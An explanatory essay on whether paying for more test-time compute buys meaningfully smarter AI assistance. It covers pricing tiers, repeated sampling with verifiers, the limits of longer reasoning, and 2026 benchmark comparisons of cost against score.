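# Whether test-time compute lets wealth buy meaningfully smarter AI assistance

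## Why AI might differ from products that rich and poor share

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. More of it can produce better answers, but each use costs money, so a person with a large budget may be able to buy a better assistant, not just more use of the same one. Many mass-market products, by contrast, are the same for rich and poor buyers. Andy Warhol wrote in *The Philosophy of Andy Warhol* (1975) that the president and Liz Taylor drink the same Coca-Cola as the man on the corner, and that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". He contrasted this with Europe, where the aristocracy used to eat partridge and the peasants porridge.

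For a time, AI assistants fitted Warhol's description, since anyone could buy the best system on the market for about a dollar a day. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) quoted the Coke passage and argued that test-time compute ends this equality. He pointed out that OpenAI had begun to charge ten times as much for access to the version of ChatGPT that used the most test-time compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limited his forecast to the next couple of years and left open how equal access might be in the long run.

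Two months after Ord's essay, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the same market as still equal in *Power to the people* (2025). "Money can't buy better ChatGPT," he wrote, adding that Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o model as everyone else. OpenAI's more expensive plan already existed by then, so Ord described what was on sale more accurately, though Karpathy may have been right about what most people would notice. They agreed on the mechanism. Karpathy asked how far performance rises with spending, which he called its dynamic range. Larger training runs, more test-time compute and using several models together all widen the range. Distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, narrows it. Karpathy warned that if the range grows wide, the children of the elite will have "GPT-8-pro-max-high" as a tutor and other children "GPT-6 mini".

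### What makes a product the same for everyone

Commodity parity means that rich and ordinary consumers use the same product because no better one is for sale. It tends to arise when a product is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, and the maker cannot use extra money to make a better unit.

Phones show how the conditions interact. Pixel Envy's *Legroom Becomes Equal* extends Warhol's remark to the iPhone, arguing that a billionaire can buy better homes and cars than other people but not a better phone. If a phone costs F to develop and c per unit to make, a maker with N buyers must recover F/N + c from each. One commenter on *Where's the $100k iPhone?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, put F at roughly $1 billion. Before adding c, that comes to $10,000 per phone when spread over the 100,000 richest people and $10 when spread over 100 million ordinary buyers.

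A billionaire could easily pay the $10,000, so high development costs cannot be the whole explanation. The luxury phone maker Vertu lists one model at $504,000, but most of the price seems to go on rubies, emeralds and diamonds. Another commenter argued that extra money can do little to improve a phone, because the best chips anyone can buy are only about one generation ahead of the average, and an ordinary phone already costs so much per kilogram that its maker can afford nearly any useful material. The essay favours the speed of innovation as the explanation, since nobody wants to spend $100,000 on a device that next year's ordinary model will beat. That deterrent is weaker for test-time compute, because someone who pays for a better answer today uses it today, whatever a cheaper model can do next year.

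Rich and poor people have never used the same products for everything. *Where's the $100k iPhone?* also lists needs for which the most expensive option costs perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much as the cheapest: a private jet against an occasional commercial flight, or an elite school at $50,000 a year against a free public one. Some of that money buys only status. A $10 Casio and a $100,000 Rolex, for example, tell the time about equally well. Money more clearly buys quality when it pays for experts. A private chef, tutor or lawyer spends hours on one client's needs, and a richer client can pay for more hours or for a more skilled person.

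A copy of the best version of a piece of software costs no more than a copy of a worse one, which might suggest that rich and poor will use the same software, just as they drink the same Coke. In *Information Goods and Vertical Differentiation*, Bhargava and Choudhary (2001) modelled a monopolist that chooses which quality levels to sell. They found that selling several levels is not optimal when the best version also has the best ratio of benefit to cost, as is true of many information goods.

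Sellers nevertheless make inferior versions on purpose, and Varian (1997) explains why in *Versioning Information Goods*. Suppose a wealthy customer values the full version of a program at $100 and the basic version at $60, while a poorer customer will pay $30 for the basic one. If the basic version sells for $30, the wealthy customer comes out $30 ahead by buying it, so the seller can charge at most $70 for the full version. If the seller degrades the basic version until it is worth $40 to the wealthy customer and $25 to the poorer one, the seller earns $5 less from each poorer customer but can raise the price of the full version to $85. IBM did something similar with a printer, adding a chip that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. Varian traces the strategy back to nineteenth-century railways, which left third-class carriages without roofs to deter passengers who could afford second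 class. Low copying costs therefore make it possible to offer everyone the same quality, but sellers can still choose not to.

### How AI turns money into better work

Training produces a model, and inference is any later use of it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared training to an employee's schooling and inference to the time the employee gets for a particular job. A model that answers at once is like an employee who must write a client's report in one go. Given ten times as long, the model can draft, criticise and revise its answer, and show the user only the final version. The developer pays for training once, however many customers the model has, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

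The two kinds of spending can partly replace each other. Ord's essay offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective scale-up = training scale-up + 0.7 × inference scale-up

By this rule, a user who pays for 100 times the usual inference (two orders of magnitude) gets roughly what 25 times as much training compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) would have given. This figure is an average, and the gains vary widely between tasks. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable solutions, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A user can also spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest.

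Test-time compute removes one of the three conditions for commodity parity, that money can't buy a better unit. Training is still a high fixed cost, and serving one more customer can still be cheap if that customer is content with quick answers. But a better answer from the same trained model now costs more to produce. This weakens the reason Bhargava and Choudhary gave for selling a single version, because if ten times the computation brings less than ten times the benefit, the best version no longer has the best ratio of benefit to cost.

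OpenAI's plans soon followed this logic. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said free users would get the coming GPT-5 model at "the standard intelligence setting" and subscribers would get a higher one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will offer free ChatGPT users unlimited access to GPT-5*. That August, Altman backed away from offering GPT-5 Pro, the most computation-heavy version, to subscribers on the $20 plan. "We do not have the compute to do it right now," he said, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade*. A rival could have undercut IBM because the slow printer cost no less to make than the fast one, but a rival would have needed enough chips to give everyone GPT-5 Pro.

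Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A reasoning model produces extra tokens, called reasoning tokens, to work through a problem before it responds. OpenAI's developer guide says a model may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these, depending on the problem. Customers do not see reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At that rate, a 500-token answer costs about 5 cents to write with 500 tokens of reasoning and $1.50 with 29,500.

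Customers can influence that number through a setting called reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max. The setting affects the whole output, including the model's use of tools, but it does not set a strict budget. Even at low effort, the model still reasons about a sufficiently hard problem. A higher level does not guarantee a better result. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises customers to start at "high", which already gives most of the gain, and warns that "max" costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. Companies also have reasons to turn the setting down. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) linked the feature to business customers' worries about expensive AI bills.

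Token budgets grow much larger with agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to finish a task. Anthropic recommends its second-highest effort level for agent and coding tasks that run for more than half an hour, with token budgets in the millions. At GPT-6 Astra's price, two million tokens of output would cost $100, as much as five months of a standard subscription at about $20 a month.

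Metered prices of this kind apply mainly to developers and businesses, who pay for each token. Most consumers have a free account or a subscription whose fee doesn't change with the amount of computation they use. The seller therefore has to ration computation by limiting the number of messages, the choice of model or the reasoning effort available. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), free users got unlimited text chats with the Luna model and a button for longer reasoning. Plus and Pro subscribers got the Sol model, with a slider to adjust the amount of reasoning.

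Unlimited free chat also supports the view that parity will survive for most people. In early 2025, Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies* predicted that the cost of an ordinary query would fall close to zero and that advertising would cover it. It expected that most consumers would never learn to pick the right model or level of effort, and that expensive computation would matter mainly to businesses and heavy users. It also quotes Noam Shazeer of Google on why those buyers might spend far more. Shazeer estimated that a dollar pays for a million tokens from a very large model but only about 10,000 tokens' worth of a paperback, and that a doctor, lawyer or software engineer costs at least a million times as much as the model. That left ample room to make models more expensive and smarter. But Shazeer was counting the cost of computation, and retail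 prices leave less room. At $50 per million output tokens, a dollar buys 20,000 tokens, only twice as many as it buys in a paperback.

It is also uncertain whether the more expensive tiers will sell. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord noted that a plan costing ten times as much brings in less than the plan below if fewer than a tenth of customers buy it. If a fifth buy it, it brings in twice as much, and the company has a reason to build the next tier up.

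### What counts as meaningfully smarter

A more expensive assistant is meaningfully smarter than a cheaper one if it succeeds more often on the same tasks, completes tasks that the cheaper one never completes, or improves the outcome in the user's life.

According to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, answers to financial, medical and legal questions in an internal evaluation were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error with Luna, and 68% less likely with Sol, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. For every 100 faulty answers from the old model, Luna gave about 38 and Sol about 32, so subscribers got about a sixth fewer faulty answers than free users. That difference is real, but much smaller than the improvement both groups got from the new generation of models. Because Luna and Sol are different models, the gap between them does not isolate the effect of test-time compute.

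Success on tasks that a cheaper assistant can't do at all is a stricter standard. Suppose the cheap assistant solves a problem on one try in ten, each try is independent, and the user can recognise a correct solution. Then 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success, and the more expensive assistant mostly saves time and trouble. If the cheap assistant's chance is zero, more tries won't help. In practice, people can observe only repeated failure within a stated budget, so a claim that the cheap assistant can't solve a problem depends on how hard someone tried with it.

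An answer produces a better outcome only if it changes what happens to the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model and Sol both expect the rider to stay dry and suggest a light wind layer. Sol's shorter answer wouldn't change the ride. But a small difference in success rate can matter a great deal when one mistake leads to the wrong medical treatment or a lost court case. This test is much harder to measure with benchmarks than the first two.

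None of the three is the same as getting more answers or faster ones, although sellers often include them all in the same price list. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), Plus subscribers got more usage, while Pro subscribers got a version with extended reasoning for more accurate answers, and only the Pro offer concerns quality. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode gives faster answers for twice the normal price. More answers can still lead to better ones if the user has a verifier, which is any way of telling right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite for a program. The verifier can pick a working answer from a hundred attempts, which can raise the success rate, but a user who can't judge the attempts only has more to read.

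## How extra computation improves an answer, and where it stops helping

For one hard question, a user can pay for longer reasoning, rounds of revision, many separate attempts, or a search guided by a verifier. Each can make a right answer more likely to appear somewhere in the output, but many of the limits on what money buys come from the difficulty of recognising which answer is right.

### Four ways to spend more on one question

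The simplest way to use extra computation is to have the model write more reasoning tokens before it answers. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can work out an intermediate result, use it a few lines later, and go back if it reaches a contradiction. The model can also revise whole drafts by finishing an answer, reading it and writing a new version. Both methods are forms of serial scaling, in which each piece of work builds on the last.

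In parallel scaling, the model answers the same question many times from scratch. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and a person or a program then chooses one. Search with a verifier combines serial and parallel work. In beam search, for example, the model writes several possible first steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues only from the best few. This process repeats at each step until the model has complete solutions.

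Serial scaling tends to use tokens more efficiently, while parallel scaling delivers an answer sooner. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but simultaneous attempts reached it up to 1.6 times faster.

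Parallel attempts also allow a much larger increase in computation than longer reasoning does. In early 2025, Interconnects estimated that longer reasoning multiplies the computation for a question by 2 to 10, whereas OpenAI's o3 model already multiplied it by factors of 1,000 through parallel attempts. Each extra token takes more computation to produce as the text grows, but another separate attempt takes no more than the first. A very large budget for one question is therefore likely to go mostly into parallel attempts.

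### What repeated tries buy

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

chance of at least one right answer in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 50 tries, the chance rises to about 92%, and another 50 tries add only about 7 percentage points.

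Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, mostly with 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with a single attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

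Repeated attempts could even save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. A user with a small budget and a good way of checking answers could do better than someone who bought the more expensive model.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, so each further gain took about ten times as many attempts as the one before. Extra attempts did not help every model. The Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, solved none of the problems in one set from programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

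The formula overestimates coverage when a single average p is used for problems of very different difficulty. Suppose that on each try a model has a 0.1 chance of solving any problem in half the set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average p is still 0.05, but coverage after ten tries is 33% rather than the 40% the formula gives, and it can never exceed 50%.

Real models show the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates put that figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

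Paying for a second model doesn't remove these blind spots, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. When Iyengar mixed attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, the gain was 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their errors had been independent. In a related benchmark, 26 of the 500 software issues went unsolved by all 175 AI systems that developers had submitted.

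### Choosing among the answers

The selection method that needs the least computation is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. If the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts and the most common wrong one in 30%, a vote over enough attempts will almost always pick the right answer. If those percentages are reversed, the vote will almost always pick the wrong one, so a user who pays for a thousand attempts does worse than one who takes the first answer, which is right 30% of the time.

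Voting also misses rare right answers, which are the ones that extra attempts add. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick out the right answers by voting, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with the two combined. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, despite a hundred times as many attempts.

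A verifier can pick out a rare right answer, but its mistakes limit how much extra attempts help. Suppose the model that is right 5% of the time is paired with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the verifier accepts an average of 4.5 of the 5 right answers and 4.75 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 49% of the 9.25 accepted answers are right. More attempts don't change that share, so spending more can't raise the user's chance of getting a right answer above about 49%.

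Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (here 0.045), and s the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt (here 0.0925). If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of getting a right answer after k tries is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k). This approaches a/s as k grows, because the second factor approaches 1.

| Tries | At least one right answer, p = 0.05 | Same average, but half the problems unsolvable | User ends up with a right answer, using the verifier above |
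|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 48% |
| 250 | almost 100% | 50% | 49% |

Money spent on a better verifier can raise this limit. If the verifier accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers, about 90% of accepted answers would be right. A better model also helps. If the model were right half the time, 95% of the answers the original verifier accepted would be right.

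A weak model can't always catch up with a strong one through repeated tries, because the tests used to choose an answer can accept wrong ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until their code passed basic tests, then graded the code with a much larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models would have stayed below the accuracy that GPT-4o reached on its first try. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

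Strong models produce fewer wrong programs, but those they do produce are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The strong model can still be the safer choice. If a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right program, then at these pass rates about 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

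For the 56% result on SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests both to find working solutions and to grade them, so the figure shows what a user could achieve with tests as good as the grader's. Few people who report a bug have such tests.

Stopping early can also be better when mistakes do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and took away four for a faulty one that passed the basic tests. For all four models they tested this way, the best number of tries was five or fewer, even if computation was free. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

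Where no tests exist, a user can ask other models to judge the answers, but judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority verdict of nine judgements instead of one brought no real benefit on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the share of right final answers by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 with 64.

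A model can reach the correct final answer through a faulty solution. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic grading and human inspection that persisted however many attempts the model made. The gap was wider on harder problem sets. It matters mainly to people who need the proof as well as the final number.

### Dividing a budget

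For a fixed amount of computation, the best method depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared revision, parallel attempts and search on MATH problems. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 model to revise wrong answers and to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

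Revision alone worked best on easy problems, probably because the first draft was already close. A mix of revisions and fresh attempts, which can take a different approach, worked best on harder ones. Snell and colleagues chose the method to suit each problem's difficulty and matched the usual method of sampling many answers and keeping the best, with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure doesn't include the computation needed to estimate how hard each problem is.

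Each method could also make results worse. The revision model was trained only on wrong drafts, and it turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision. To address this, the researchers used a vote or a verifier to choose an answer from the whole series of drafts. Beam search became less accurate on easy problems as its budget grew, because it found wrong solutions that scored well, some of them padded with repetitive steps.

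On problems that the model sometimes solved, extra test-time compute could let it outperform a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, no test-time method made much progress, and using the larger model worked better. A wealthy user whose question is beyond an ordinary model's reach would therefore gain more from access to a stronger model than from running the ordinary one for longer.

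Later work confirms that no simple rule suits every case. Iyengar tested several such rules on recorded answers from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, and each scored at least 2.5 points below the best division of the budget in at least one case. "Always use the strongest model" fell about 12 points short on MATH, because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one attempt by the large model, while three attempts by the small model would have solved 36% of the problems.

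Checking answers can also make results worse. When an agent made only one attempt at each software issue, using an AI reviewer to filter its fixes cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The reviewer rejected some correct fixes, and there were no other attempts to choose from.

Iyengar's planning method came within 0.8 points of the best division on problems it had not seen. The method requires first testing the models and the verifier on a pilot set of questions with known answers. A company that handles thousands of similar cases can build such a set, but a person with a single legal or medical question can't. Much of the data comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the arithmetic behind them still applies.

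### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to elicit this effect. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but 85% to 90% of the time when the researchers had it reason at length. The models tended to try to use every number in the prompt.

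In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. But giving the models a few examples of students with their real grades largely corrected the predictions, and on standard arithmetic problems the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The experiments show that longer reasoning can do harm, but tasks designed to mislead a model can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

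Other evidence is harder to interpret, because a model may write more when it is already unlikely to answer correctly. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones, but could not determine whether length caused the errors or hard questions caused both. *Re²* (2026) held the question fixed by taking 128 responses to each problem, and the longer responses were still less often right. Typically, the model had made a serious mistake early and kept writing without recovering from it. When that happens, starting over might produce a right answer, but stopping sooner would not.

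The same explanation may account for the largest drop that Gema and colleagues reported. They gave the model DeepSeek R1 fruit questions with five distracting statements in the prompt and ranked five responses to each question by length. Accuracy fell from 70% among the shortest responses to 30% among the longest. The drop did not appear when they set the reasoning budget themselves.

A cleaner test is to stop one line of reasoning at different points and ask for an answer at each. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open-weight models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, asking for 16 answers at every point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and the final answers were 9 percentage points less accurate than those at the peak. The loss was 17 points on GPQA, about 5 on AIME mathematics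 competition problems, and less than 2 on MATH-500.

These losses probably overstate what a user could gain by stopping early. Guan and colleagues identified each peak in hindsight, so a lucky run of 16 answers could count as one, and a user can't know in advance where the peak will be. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged, so for these models, reasoning past the peak wasted money more often than it caused new errors.

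The useful length of reasoning also depends on the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking set in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model gets right some of the time, and made little difference on those it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A buyer who pays for maximum reasoning on every question will therefore see no benefit on many.

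Whether extra computation helps depends on the kind of task as well as its difficulty. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges with reasoning budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens. On one set of mathematics answers, the larger budget cut a judge's accuracy from 96% to 85.5%, because the judge followed the plausible steps of wrong solutions and came to agree with them. The larger budget raised a different small model's accuracy from 71% to 95% on sentences where it had to work out what a pronoun referred to.

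Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models have a limit that no amount of computation can overcome. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on puzzles whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles and clearly better on medium ones, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left.

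Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, five times the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

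The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length is weaker. Lawsen ran only a few trials and acknowledged that most models had failed before they reached nine disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which fits easily within the models' output limits. Lawsen attributes these early failures to the models stopping to avoid a long list. Writing a well-known program is also easier than carrying out its steps without a mistake. That distinction may not matter to someone paying for results, since an assistant with tools can write the program and run it.

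### Where money buys most and least

Spending more on computation helps most where answers can be checked cheaply and reliably. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, accepts no wrong proofs, so the limit a/s is 1 and every gain in coverage becomes a gain in results. Software comes close when the tests are thorough. Even with reliable checking, extra computation helps only if the method can use it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* noted in early 2025 that many techniques reached plateaus, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. It added that developers were quickly pushing the plateaus back, and gave the example of o3, which had made use of 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

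Tasks that divide into separately checkable steps gain even more. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task on 0.8^10, or about 11%, of attempts. If a reliable check covers each step and the model can try each one up to three times, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and the whole task with probability 92%. This takes about 12 steps of work on average. If the user can check only the finished result, the same 92% requires 23 complete attempts, or 230 steps.

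Extra computation helps less when a model lacks the facts it needs. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and the difficulty lies in drawing conclusions from it. A model that has never seen a private company's sales figures can reason for an hour and still produce only a plausible guess. Voting among a thousand attempts would only select the most plausible guess. Money can help if it pays for a search or access to a database, but then the improvement comes mostly from the new information.

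Matters of taste have no equivalent of a proof checker. Brown and colleagues mention creative writing as a task that needs subjective comparison instead of a pass or a fail. A richer user can pay for a hundred versions of a wedding speech, but someone has to read them to choose one. A model could score them instead, but if it scores by what most people like, it may pick one that doesn't suit the couple. How much the user gains from the extra versions therefore depends on their own time and judgement.

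Errors of perception can be just as hard to fix with more computation. If a model misreads a 3 as an 8 in a blurred photograph of a receipt, longer reasoning will carry the wrong digit through the calculation. Fresh attempts start from the same image and are likely to repeat the mistake, so a vote among them may only confirm it. A closer crop or a sharper photograph would probably help more, and both cost very little.

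## What measurements show about paying for more reasoning

Testers can measure the effect of extra reasoning by changing only a model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, did this with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one score. On 1 September 2026, the model scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max, where it used eleven times as many output tokens. The score therefore rose by an average of a little over 2 points each time the tokens doubled. The last step, from "xhigh" to max, raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

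In most of these tests, Artificial Analysis counts only a model's first attempt at each task. The curve therefore shows the value of longer reasoning and, on agent tasks, of more steps. It leaves out what a buyer could gain by making many attempts and checking them.

### How scores and costs rise with effort

The index changed several times during 2026, so scores are comparable only within one version. Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on 1 September, 53 on 9 September (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026), and 49 on version 5, launched in October. The model stayed the same, but the tests got harder. Its cost per task rose from $3.76 to $7.63 and then to $13.04, probably because the new tasks take more work.

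On the 9 September version of the index, GPT-6 Astra cost 82 cents per task at low effort and $3.26 at max effort, where it tied with Fable 5.1. On version 5, the same settings cost $1.42 and $6.24. The table gives both models' version 5 scores, from Artificial Analysis's pages on OpenAI's Astra and *Claude Fable 5.1*. The token counts are for the whole index.

| Effort | Astra: score | Astra: output tokens | Astra: minutes per task | Fable 5.1: score |
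|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 38 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 43 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 47 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 50 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 49 |

Raising Astra's reasoning setting from low to medium, its default, adds 9 points and uses 77% more tokens. Going from medium to max adds only 5 more points and triples both the tokens and the wait. Fable 5.1 improves more steadily, but its last step, to max, costs about $2 more per task and lowers the score by a point. That drop could be chance, but it gives a buyer no reason to pay for max.

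Other models improve much more at higher effort settings. On version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, which cost about ten times as much per task ($10.04 against $0.98). Someone who could afford that model only at low effort would get a much weaker assistant.

The last increases in reasoning effort were also expensive for the models released in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scored 61 at xhigh effort for $6.44 per task. At high effort, it matched the 60 points of Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier Google model, for less than half of Carbon's $7.76. Moving from high to xhigh effort therefore added one point and raised the cost per task by more than $2.56, or at least 65%.

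Extra effort seems to have lowered Neon's score on one test in the index, GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Neon passed 167 of 500 attempts (33.4%) at high effort and 140 of 500 (28.0%) at xhigh. In *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, the developer Flavio Copes (2026) also advised staying on high because xhigh is rarely worth it.

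Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, it scored 65 at max effort, and each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. That is 4 points more than Neon at xhigh, for four times the money and twice the time. The French trade publication LeMagIT judged in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) that Fable 5.2 was worth using only at high effort and was less effective at medium and low. GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort ranked between Fable 5.2 and Neon. Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol offered the best score for the money at most levels of spending.

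### Choosing a better model instead

A buyer can often gain more by changing models than by raising the effort setting. On version 5 of the index, GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort scored 55 at $1.27 per task. That is 20 points more than Opus 5.5 at low effort, for 29 cents more, and about 3 points less than Opus 5.5 at max effort, for an eighth of the cost. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems in the index, Sol scored 69% and Opus scored 61%. Someone spending about a dollar per task could therefore get most of the performance that $10 bought, if they knew which model to pick.

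Cheaper new models can also match expensive ones quickly. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 60 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Less than six weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5, at a cost per task of $2.03 against $2.75 for Fable 5. The company called the two effectively tied, though Fable 5 still had better factual knowledge. Opus 5 thus matched Fable 5's overall score for 26% less, while the last effort step on Fable 5.1 added one point for 38% more.

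A model that writes more tokens isn't necessarily better. Three models scored 53 on the version of the index in use in September. GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task, Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000, and Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), wrote 62,000.

### How much recent progress came from inference

If AI improves mainly because models reason for longer, people with small budgets may not be able to afford the improvements. But everyone who can use a new model benefits if training has made it better at a given length of reasoning. Ord tried to separate these two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025).

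Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He assumed that Anthropic had made Sonnet 3.7 by training this older model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Ord drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts, then measured how far below the line the older model fell. That distance is the gain from training when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from reasoning for longer.

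On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, training raised scores by 6 percentage points when the length of reasoning stayed the same. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (15 of 24 points) and 92% on a mock mathematics competition (45 of 49 points). Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated its share at about half.

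These percentages measure the part of the improvement that users have to pay for again with every question. They don't show that the older model could have made the same gains by writing more, because, as Ord points out, training also taught the newer model how to use longer reasoning productively. The figures come from one pair of models, and Ord could not repeat the analysis for later generations without data that only the developers have.

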